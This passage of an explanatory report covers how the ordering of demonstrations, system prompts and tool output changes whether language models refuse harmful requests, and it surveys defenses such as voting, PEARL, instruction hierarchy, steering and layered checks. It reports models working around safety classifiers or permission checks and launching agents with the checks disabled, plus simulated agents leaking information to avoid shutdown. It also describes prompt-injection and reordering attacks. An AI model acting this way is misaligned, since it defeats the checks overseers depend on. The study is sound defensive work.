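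On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the vote scored up to 1.4 points below the average single run. This is weak evidence against voting, because PIQA questions have only two options and therefore two orders, so the vote is tied whenever the orders disagree. Egressy and Stühmer broke ties at random, which on average gives the same score as a single run.

The main drawback is the number of runs, which is 24 for four options and would be 40,320 for eight demonstrations. Rotations require far fewer runs, but as Egressy and Stühmer note, they don't guarantee the same answer for every starting order. The rotations of ABC never include ACB, so an attacker who swaps two examples gets a different set of runs. A developer could instead draw a few random orders for each request, which would at least keep the attacker from choosing the order.

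For refusal, the rule for combining the runs would also affect the balance between safety and over-refusal. Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones in any given order, and its errors are independent across five orders.

| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One order | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Refuse if any of the five refuses | 0.03% | 23% |

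Some requests are difficult in every order, so real errors are not independent and the actual changes would be smaller. The developer can shuffle only material whose order does not affect its meaning, which excludes the turns of a real conversation.

### Encoding examples separately

A model can also process each demonstration separately and combine the results internally. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploiting the Potential of Seq2Seq Models as Robust Few-Shot Learners* with T5, an encoder-decoder model. The encoder processes the input, letting each token draw on text before and after it, and the decoder then writes the reply.

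Lee and colleagues paired each demonstration with the request and encoded the pairs separately. In *late fusion*, the decoder also handles each pair separately, and the model adds up the resulting probabilities for each token of the reply:

P(next token) ∝ Σ_j P(next token | demonstration j, request, reply so far).

Late fusion uses a sum, which is the same in any order, so it removes order effects by design. In *early fusion*, the model joins the encoded pairs end to end, and the decoder draws on all of them at once.

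They tested all 120 orders of five demonstrations on four language tasks, with 50 questions per task.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B (decoder only) | 52.2% | 2.0 |
| T5, ordinary prompt | 60.6% | 4.5 |
| T5, early fusion | 68.0% | 0.0 |
| T5, late fusion | 67.5% | 0.0 |

With early fusion, order still changed the probabilities slightly, but never enough to affect a score. Both methods assume that the model doesn't need to compare the demonstrations with one another. Across 11 tasks with five demonstrations, early fusion raised T5's average accuracy from 52.1% to 58.1%, but it lowered accuracy by about 2 points on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

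Current chat models are generally decoder-only, and their causal attention makes later examples depend on earlier ones. Early attempts to reduce this dependence blocked attention between examples and gave them all the same position numbers. *RoToR* (2025) cites the objection that this does little more than average over separate prompts. A later method, PINE, treats each example in turn as if it came last, so that each can attend to all the others.

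Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, measured how such designs affect performance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small older model, with eight examples per prompt. Ordinary prompting scored 41.9 on average, and three ways of encoding examples separately scored 30.7, 38.1 and 41.4. Letting all the examples attend to one another scored 39.4. Fang and colleagues attribute this last drop to leakage, because each example can then draw on its own answer, so the model no longer learns by predicting it.

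InvICL puts every example in the prompt twice. The model encodes the first copies separately. It then encodes each second copy using the first copies of all the other examples, and processes the request using the second copies. This lets the model encode each example in the context of the others without access to that example's own answer. InvICL averaged 42.4, which is not clearly better than ordinary prompting given variation of about one point in each score. Its lead was larger on tasks from subjects absent from training, at 48.4 to 43.6. The method requires twice as many examples in the prompt and a round of fine-tuning.

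Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM takes the simpler approach of keeping the items in a set separate. It starts position numbering from the same value for each item and prevents tokens in one item from attending to tokens in another. Both changes are necessary. If the statements "Paris is great" and "London is awful" share position numbers, a model with unrestricted attention cannot match each adjective to its city.

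Egressy and Stühmer prove that Set-LLM's output is the same in every order. With extra pretraining, the Gemma 2B version scored 65.0% on ARC-Challenge in every order. Across five models and four tests, Set-LLM beat the majority vote in 16 of 20 comparisons while using one run per question. But they had to fine-tune each model separately for each test, and all the tests were multiple choice. They also had to run the models with 32-bit arithmetic, because at lower precision, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly.

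Methods designed to be order-invariant aren't always invariant in practice. When Chu and colleagues applied PINE to Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on all five tasks, and consistency fell by 6 to 8. An exactly invariant method should be 100% consistent unless replies are sampled randomly, so something in the setup must have allowed order or chance to affect the replies. Chu and colleagues don't explain the result.

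If a program always sorts a block of examples alphabetically before the model receives the prompt, the order in which someone submitted them has no effect. Sorting makes the order predictable, but the alphabetical order could itself be a bad one, and an attacker could reword examples to move them. A model could in principle learn to put its examples in a standard order internally, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a decoder made only of attention layers cannot learn to undo a shuffle, even when its input describes the shuffle. In the paper's experiments, removing causal attention raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

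All of these methods require software to identify which parts of the prompt form an unordered set. A developer can mark a block of demonstrations as a set, but an attacker's demonstrations may look like ordinary conversation turns, which the model has to keep in order. Order invariance also doesn't determine how often a model refuses. Gemma-4-31B's compliance varied by about 35 points across the arrangements in the refusal study, and an invariant version might comply at the highest rate in that range.

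### Training for every order

The simplest training method is to shuffle the examples. Chu and colleagues made eight shuffled copies of each of 2,000 training prompts per task and fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on them. Consistency was higher than after training on the original prompts in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task, but accuracy was lower in 14. Consistency can rise while accuracy falls because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every order still counts as consistent. On GSM8K's math problems, Llama-3.2-3B's consistency rose slightly, from 56.8% to 58.0%, while its accuracy fell from 22.9% to 14.4%.

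Shuffling may not be the only cause of the lost accuracy, because the models also trained on eight times as many prompts with the same questions and answers, which can lead to memorization. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) points out that shuffling makes a model less likely to use order but doesn't remove its ability to do so.

Chu and colleagues' alternative is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question in several orders and learns from its own results. Let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, R_q the average for one question across orders, and b the average over all questions in the batch. Before rescaling, the learning signal for an answer is

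A = α(R_q − b) + (1 − α)(R − R_q).

The first term favors questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favors correct answers over wrong ones to the same question. The experiments used α = 0.5, so R_q cancels out and A = ½(R − b). Every correct answer then counts equally, with no separate reward for stability. Accuracy still rose in all 15 combinations and consistency in 14, mostly by small amounts. Llama's consistency on GSM8K reached only 58.5%.

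*PEARL* targets the worst order directly. Let ℓ(θ; Π) be the error of a model with weights θ when its demonstrations are in order Π. Training on random orders minimizes the average error:

min over θ of E[ average over Π of ℓ(θ; Π) ],

where E is the average over training examples. Permutation-robust training minimizes the error under the worst order for each example:

min over θ of E[ max over Π of ℓ(θ; Π) ].

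This is a *minimax* problem because it minimizes the maximum error across orders. Suppose one model has errors of 0.2 and 1.0 in two orders, and another has 0.7 in both. Training that minimizes average error selects the first model, whose average is 0.6 against 0.7. Minimax training selects the second, because its worst error is 0.7 instead of 1.0.

In *PEARL*, Chen and colleagues use a small network to propose bad orders, because checking every order during training would be too slow. The network estimates how much harder the task would become if two demonstrations swapped places, turns these estimates into probabilities for whole orders, and samples one. It learns to increase the language model's error while the language model learns to reduce it. The developer discards the small network after training, so generating replies takes no more computation than before.

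Llama-3-8B was trained on 13 language tasks and tested on four others, with every order of the demonstrations tried. The scores, out of 100, measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Demonstrations | Average, ordinary training | Average, PEARL | Worst order, ordinary training | Worst order, PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.3 | 62.9 | 49.4 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 63.1 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 30.6 | 39.6 |

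Training on randomly shuffled demonstrations raised the worst-case score much less than PEARL did, to only 31.8 with four demonstrations. PEARL's advantage over ordinary training therefore comes mainly from concentrating on difficult orders. But even after PEARL, the worst order of four demonstrations scored 23.5 points below the average, compared with 29.1 before.

To use PEARL for refusal, a developer would have to count errors on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The small network that acts as the attacker in PEARL's minimax problem can only rearrange the demonstrations it gets. It would also need to be able to write new ones, as a real attacker can.

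### Ranking text by source

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritize text by its source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages. The training examples show the model following lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, and replying as if conflicting lower-ranked instructions weren't there.

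If the training worked perfectly, a safety rule in the system prompt would keep its authority however much user text came after it. Tests of the method usually measure whether a model obeys the higher-ranked source in a conflict, but the system prompt nearly always comes first, so they don't show whether the model ignores position. To separate the effect of rank from that of position, an experimenter would have to vary the rule's label and position independently.

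Training a model on conflicting commands may do little to weaken the effect of an attacker's demonstrations, because these influence the model by showing a pattern of compliance rather than by giving instructions. Other kinds of safety training can change how a model responds to demonstrations. Preference optimization seems to have done this for benign demonstrations in OLMo.

### Acting on every token

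The remaining methods change the model's internal state while it runs. Refusal steering, for example, adds a vector v to the state h_t of each token t:

h_t ← h_t + α·v.

The number α sets the steering strength, which doesn't depend on a token's distance from the system prompt. In Lowet and Kurzeja's long-context tests, refusal steering and constitutional adapters kept working after safety prompts stopped helping.

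An operator can also adjust the strength without retraining, for example by raising it when a conversation looks suspicious. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, the model blocked more attacks at higher settings but also refused more harmless requests. Refusal steering has no natural setting, so they searched for one and chose α = 0.3. The adapters worked at the strength used in training (α = 1). Most of their results come from one small model, and the effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in three other model families. Only someone who controls how the model runs can use the method.

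Vectors can replace demonstrations as well as safety rules. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) condenses a set of demonstrations into a single vector and finds that the vector changes little with the choice of examples. *DeCoVec* (2026) applies a similar vector when the model chooses each word. With one ordinary prompting method, Qwen2-7B scored between 43.4% and 49.2% on math problems across three orders of the examples. The vector improved the score in all three orders, but that doesn't necessarily mean the scores varied less between orders.

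A more targeted intervention would act on the attention heads that cause order effects. Gao and Gao found that three heads account for most of the order effect in SmolLM3, one of the small models they studied. Nobody has identified the corresponding heads for refusal.

Resistance to distance also differs from resistance to reordering. Suppose a model complies with 60% of harmful requests in one order of demonstrations and 25% in another, and an intervention lowers the log-odds of compliance by 2 in both. The rates fall to about 17% and 4%. The model is much safer in either order, and the gap has narrowed from 35 points to about 13. But the odds of compliance are still 4.5 times as high in the worse order, so an attacker who can choose the order keeps the same relative advantage.

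## Whether prompt-level defenses are stable enough to deploy

Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods makes refusal independent of a prompt's arrangement, so a developer who relies on prompt text has to decide how much instability is acceptable in the product. Benchmark results are only a partial guide because the researcher sets the length of the conversation, chooses every message and tests one version of a model. Conversations in a deployed product may end after one question or run for weeks, and they may include unchecked documents pasted in by users or web pages and emails from strangers fetched by agents. The provider may also replace the model, and people trying to get around a safeguard learn from their failures.

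### Who controls each part of the prompt

Order sensitivity is most dangerous when an attacker can choose the order, so a defense's stability depends partly on who writes the text at each position in the prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Usual author | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Normally can't edit it, but can add later text that weakens it |
| Earlier turns | User and model | Steer them, or invent them with access to the message list |
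| Current request | User | Write all of it |
| Text after the request | Developer's program | Normally can't edit it, but can prepare the model to disregard it |
| Tool output | Websites, files, other people | Write whatever the tool will retrieve |

In a simple chat, every user message passes through the developer's program before it reaches the model, so developers can always put their own text last. SafeEnd depends on this arrangement.

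Keeping a safety rule at the end of the prompt is harder when the model runs as an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort an inbox, and the program puts the rule after the request. When the model calls the email tool, the program adds the emails to the prompt, so text from whoever wrote them now follows the rule. To keep the rule last, the program must insert it again after every tool result, perhaps hundreds of times in one task. If it leaves every copy of a 60-token rule in place, 200 steps add 12,000 tokens. Deleting the previous copy each time avoids this and adds little computation, because the only old text the model has to reprocess is its own latest output.

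Even then, the rule is last only until the model starts writing, and a model that reasons at length before acting may put thousands of tokens between the rule and its decision. It is unclear whether a model's own reasoning weakens a rule as much as other text does. An agent that starts other agents may also write their prompts, so the developer's program has to add the safety text to those prompts.

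People can write tool output without having access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruitment tool that uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides text in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. This is called *prompt injection*. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the piece in December 2025 as guidance for security professionals.

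### Failures do not average out

Survey researchers can deal with order effects by averaging the two halves of a split-ballot experiment. If the option listed last gains two points in each half, the gains roughly cancel. A few unusual answers do little harm because the researchers only need the total.

A safeguard has to work on each prompt, because refusing one dangerous request doesn't make up for answering another. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests with one prompt order and 40% with another. The average of 22.5% fairly describes the model's overall tendency, but the safeguard fails 40% of the time against a user who can choose the order.

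Small failure rates also add up. SafeEnd left an attack success rate of about 4% in its many-shot tests. At that rate, a million adversarial attempts would produce 40,000 harmful replies on average. This expected number doesn't require the attempts to be independent. The chance that one person succeeds at least once in n attempts does, if the formula is

1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Attempts by one person | Chance of at least one success |
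|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 17 | 50% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

Real attempts may not be independent, which can make an attacker's chance of success lower or higher than the table implies. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 40% of the time and the others never do. The overall rate is still 4%, but someone who picks a request at random and tries it ten times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 34% if the attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from failures can do much better. If the chance of success starts at 4% and rises by two points after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 76%.

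Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 prompt-injection attacks against several models in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that had transferred well between models. Against the earlier Claude Fable 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 8% to 9%. It was probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at those added little. Because the attacks came from a fixed collection, these figures don't measure how much an attacker would gain by learning from earlier attempts.

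In evaluations, defenses have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them than against fixed lists of attacks, and Anthropic warns that results on fixed lists can create a false sense of security.

Failures can also cluster in time, because once someone finds an arrangement that gets past the defense, other people can copy it. A failure rate that averages 4% over a year could be 1% for eleven months and 37% in the twelfth, and a test in any of the first eleven would miss the problem.

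Even a defense with a measured attack success rate of zero can fail. If an attack fails in all 500 independent tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the 95% upper limit), which would mean about 6,000 successes in a million attempts.

A service can reduce the risk by limiting attempts. If it stops a person after five failures, the chance of success stays at 18%, assuming that attempts are independent and the person doesn't open new accounts. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, such as failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

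### How current frontier models behave

Most studies of order sensitivity used small open models or commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. Anthropic's September 2026 tests used much stronger models, but they compare results with and without a system prompt and don't isolate the effect of its position.

Anthropic tested each model through its API with no system prompt, and again on its consumer service, claude.ai, with the service's system prompt. The single-message requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the multi-turn tests, another Claude model played a user following a script of aims and tactics. The tests ran without the real-time monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. Each cell gives the result without the system prompt, then with it.

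| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Child safety conversations handled well | Election conversations handled well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% | 84% → 100% | 90% → 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 86% → 99% | 91% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 88% → 96% | 91% → 87% |
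| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% → 99.54% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 88% → 98% | 88% → 93% |

With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's failure rate on single harmful requests fell by a factor of 11, from 5.33% to 0.47%, while Opus 5's fell by a factor of 2.5. Some of the failures were mild. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mainly on questions about illegal drugs, where it often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Anthropic counted many such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

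The results also show that a system prompt can offset a decline in the underlying model. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. With one, both failed slightly less than 0.5% of the time. A developer who had tested the models only with the system prompt would have missed the decline.

The system prompt also increased over-refusal. For Fable 5.1, it prevented 486 harmful replies per 10,000 harmful requests and caused 34 wrong refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If sensitive but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the wrong refusals will outnumber the harmful replies prevented. The prompt may still be worth using, because a harmful reply usually does more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

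A rough signal-detection calculation suggests that the system prompts mainly made the models more ready to refuse. The calculation counts every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal, but some redirect the user instead, so the numbers are approximate. With the prompt, Opus 5's discriminability, d′, went from 4.9 to 4.8, while its criterion, c, fell from 0.67 to 0.21. Sonnet 5's d′ rose slightly, from 4.4 to 4.6, and its criterion fell from 0.34 to −0.12. Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern.

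In conversations, the system prompt helped all four models with child safety but made no clear difference to how they handled elections, where the margins of error were 4 to 6 points. The child safety results show that a system prompt can still work after several turns in a frontier model. By contrast, Lowet and Kurzeja's safety prompts barely reduced the success of a multi-turn attack on a model with 4 billion parameters. The attackers, subjects and prompts also differed, so model size may not explain the difference in results.

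Anthropic's reviewers still found that, in long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The system prompt reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even over longer trajectories (sequences of messages and actions). The company credits new training techniques, so the improvement is not evidence that safety prompts have become more reliable.

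### From chat to tools

A defense tested in chat may not work as well in an agent, because access to tools can itself make a model refuse less. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks with and without tools for carrying them out. Refusal fell in every model, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Three of the models were also in Dai and Patel's study of demonstration order:

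| Model | Refusal in plain conversation | Tools available, told to reply in words | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools available, changed the refusal rate by at most about 8 points. Most of the drop in refusals came from making the tools available and telling the model to use them. The exact differences between conditions are uncertain because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to detect compliance in conversation but looked for particular tool calls in the other conditions.

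When tools were available, the models' internal states still contained information about harm, but the models needed stronger signs of harm before they refused. In signal-detection terms, this resembles a higher response criterion. Reordering demonstrations barely affected GPT-OSS-20B's compliance, yet its refusal rate fell by 20 points when it had tools and instructions to use them, so relying on one kind of stability test is risky.

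Claude models also sometimes carry out harmful tasks as agents. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in the coding tool Claude Code, with that product's system prompt in place, and 85.7% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. A developer relying on refusal alone would have had no defense against the remaining 9.7% and 14.3%. These refusal rates are lower than those for chat requests, but the tasks also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of giving the model tools.

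### What official guidance recommends

Security bodies advise developers not to treat prompt text as a dependable barrier. David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which make the database treat the input as data. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data both reach it as tokens. Marking outside text as data and training the model to prioritize instructions both make attacks harder, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

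The NCSC guidance therefore focuses on limiting the damage. It advises developers to use ordinary software checks to restrict what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. When a model processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person would have. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not be able to use privileged tools.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security risks. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to use system prompts as a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who bypasses the prompt can exceed the limit, so the bank's own software should enforce it. OWASP also warns that attackers can work out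 many of a prompt's rules by watching how the model replies. A developer who adds the same safety text to every request, as SafeEnd does, should therefore assume that attackers will learn what it contains.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of the top ten LLM risks and advised developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past a model's instructions. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to the effort that teams put into prevention, which is plausible but hard to verify.

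This guidance fits agents better than chat. Ordinary software can block every payment above $5,000, but no simple rule can decide whether an explanation of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. OWASP recommends checking a model's output with an independent system, but for harmful text that system is usually another model, which also makes mistakes. Developers who follow the guidance still have a reason to keep a safety prompt in chat, as long as the prompt isn't their only defense.

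### The case for prompt text, and the case against

Prompt-level defenses are attractive largely for practical reasons. A company that uses a commercial model through a programming interface can edit the prompt but not the model's weights or internal states. Even some simple filters are unavailable. Chen and colleagues could not test GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro with a filter that flags improbable text, because it needs token probabilities that these services did not provide. A developer can change a safety rule in minutes, whereas retraining requires data, computing power and a new round of tests. A short rule also adds little to the cost of each reply.

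Anthropic's production prompt and SafeEnd both reduced failures by a factor of ten or more in some tests, with little over-refusal. It would be a mistake to remove a prompt this effective because it is imperfect.

The main objection is that these benefits depend on conditions the developer may not control. Moving the same safety example can remove most of its effect, and in one model a system prompt did more harm than good after enough filler. Parts of a prompt can also interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues recommend combining examples with a safety prompt that describes a role, but not with one that describes a task. Their results are too mixed to support a general rule, so a developer should test the exact combination.

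There is little evidence on how well prompt-level defenses hold up against adaptive attackers, and some of it is unfavorable. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, system prompts protected less well against an adaptive attack than refusal steering did. The prompts also had no significant effect on five kinds of misaligned behavior (harmful conduct that the model itself initiates), while refusal steering and adapters reduced it. In simulated office tasks, where the model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down, the long constitution prompt worked better than the short safety prompt but less well than the adapters. A prompt written to stop misuse may therefore do little to stop an agent from choosing harmful actions itself.

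### Which uses can tolerate the instability

Prompt text is enough to set tone and scope. If a cooking assistant drifts into tax advice or becomes too formal after 50 messages, the user will usually notice and the damage will be small. The developer can repeat the instruction during long conversations and occasionally check a sample of them.

A prompt-level defense can also be enough for low-stakes filtering, such as stopping a shop's chatbot from swearing or recommending a competitor. A determined user will sometimes get around it, but gains little more than a screenshot that embarrasses the shop. The developer should test the prompt in conversations as long as those customers have, count wrong refusals, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. The average failure rate is a reasonable guide here because ordinary customers matter more than attackers.

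When failures could cause real harm, a safety prompt is worth having as one of several layers of defense. Suppose a prompt lets through 4% of adversarial attempts and an output filter misses 5% of the resulting harmful replies. If their errors are independent, 0.2% of attempts succeed, or 2,000 in a million. But the attempts that defeat the prompt may also tend to produce replies that the filter misses. If the filter missed half of those replies, 20,000 attempts in a million would succeed. The developer therefore has to test the layers together, and then without the prompt to see how much it adds.

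Layers of defense are more likely to fail independently if they check different things. In some of its agent products, Anthropic uses one check on the tool results entering the model and another on the actions the model tries to take. An attacker who hides an instruction from the first check still has to get a dangerous action past the second.

The evidence does not support using prompt text as the sole safeguard against serious harm. To show with 95% confidence that a defense fails less than once in a million attempts, a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. That is more than the total number of replies in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts, and the result would apply only to the mix of attacks and arrangements tested. A model update would require new tests, and an attacker could still choose an arrangement the developer never tried.

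For agents, the stronger safeguard must also be one the model cannot bypass or disable. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with those checks disabled, to finish the user's task. A developer can limit the damage by withholding dangerous permissions. If that would make the product useless and the remaining risk is still too high, David C advises that the task may not be a good use for a language model.
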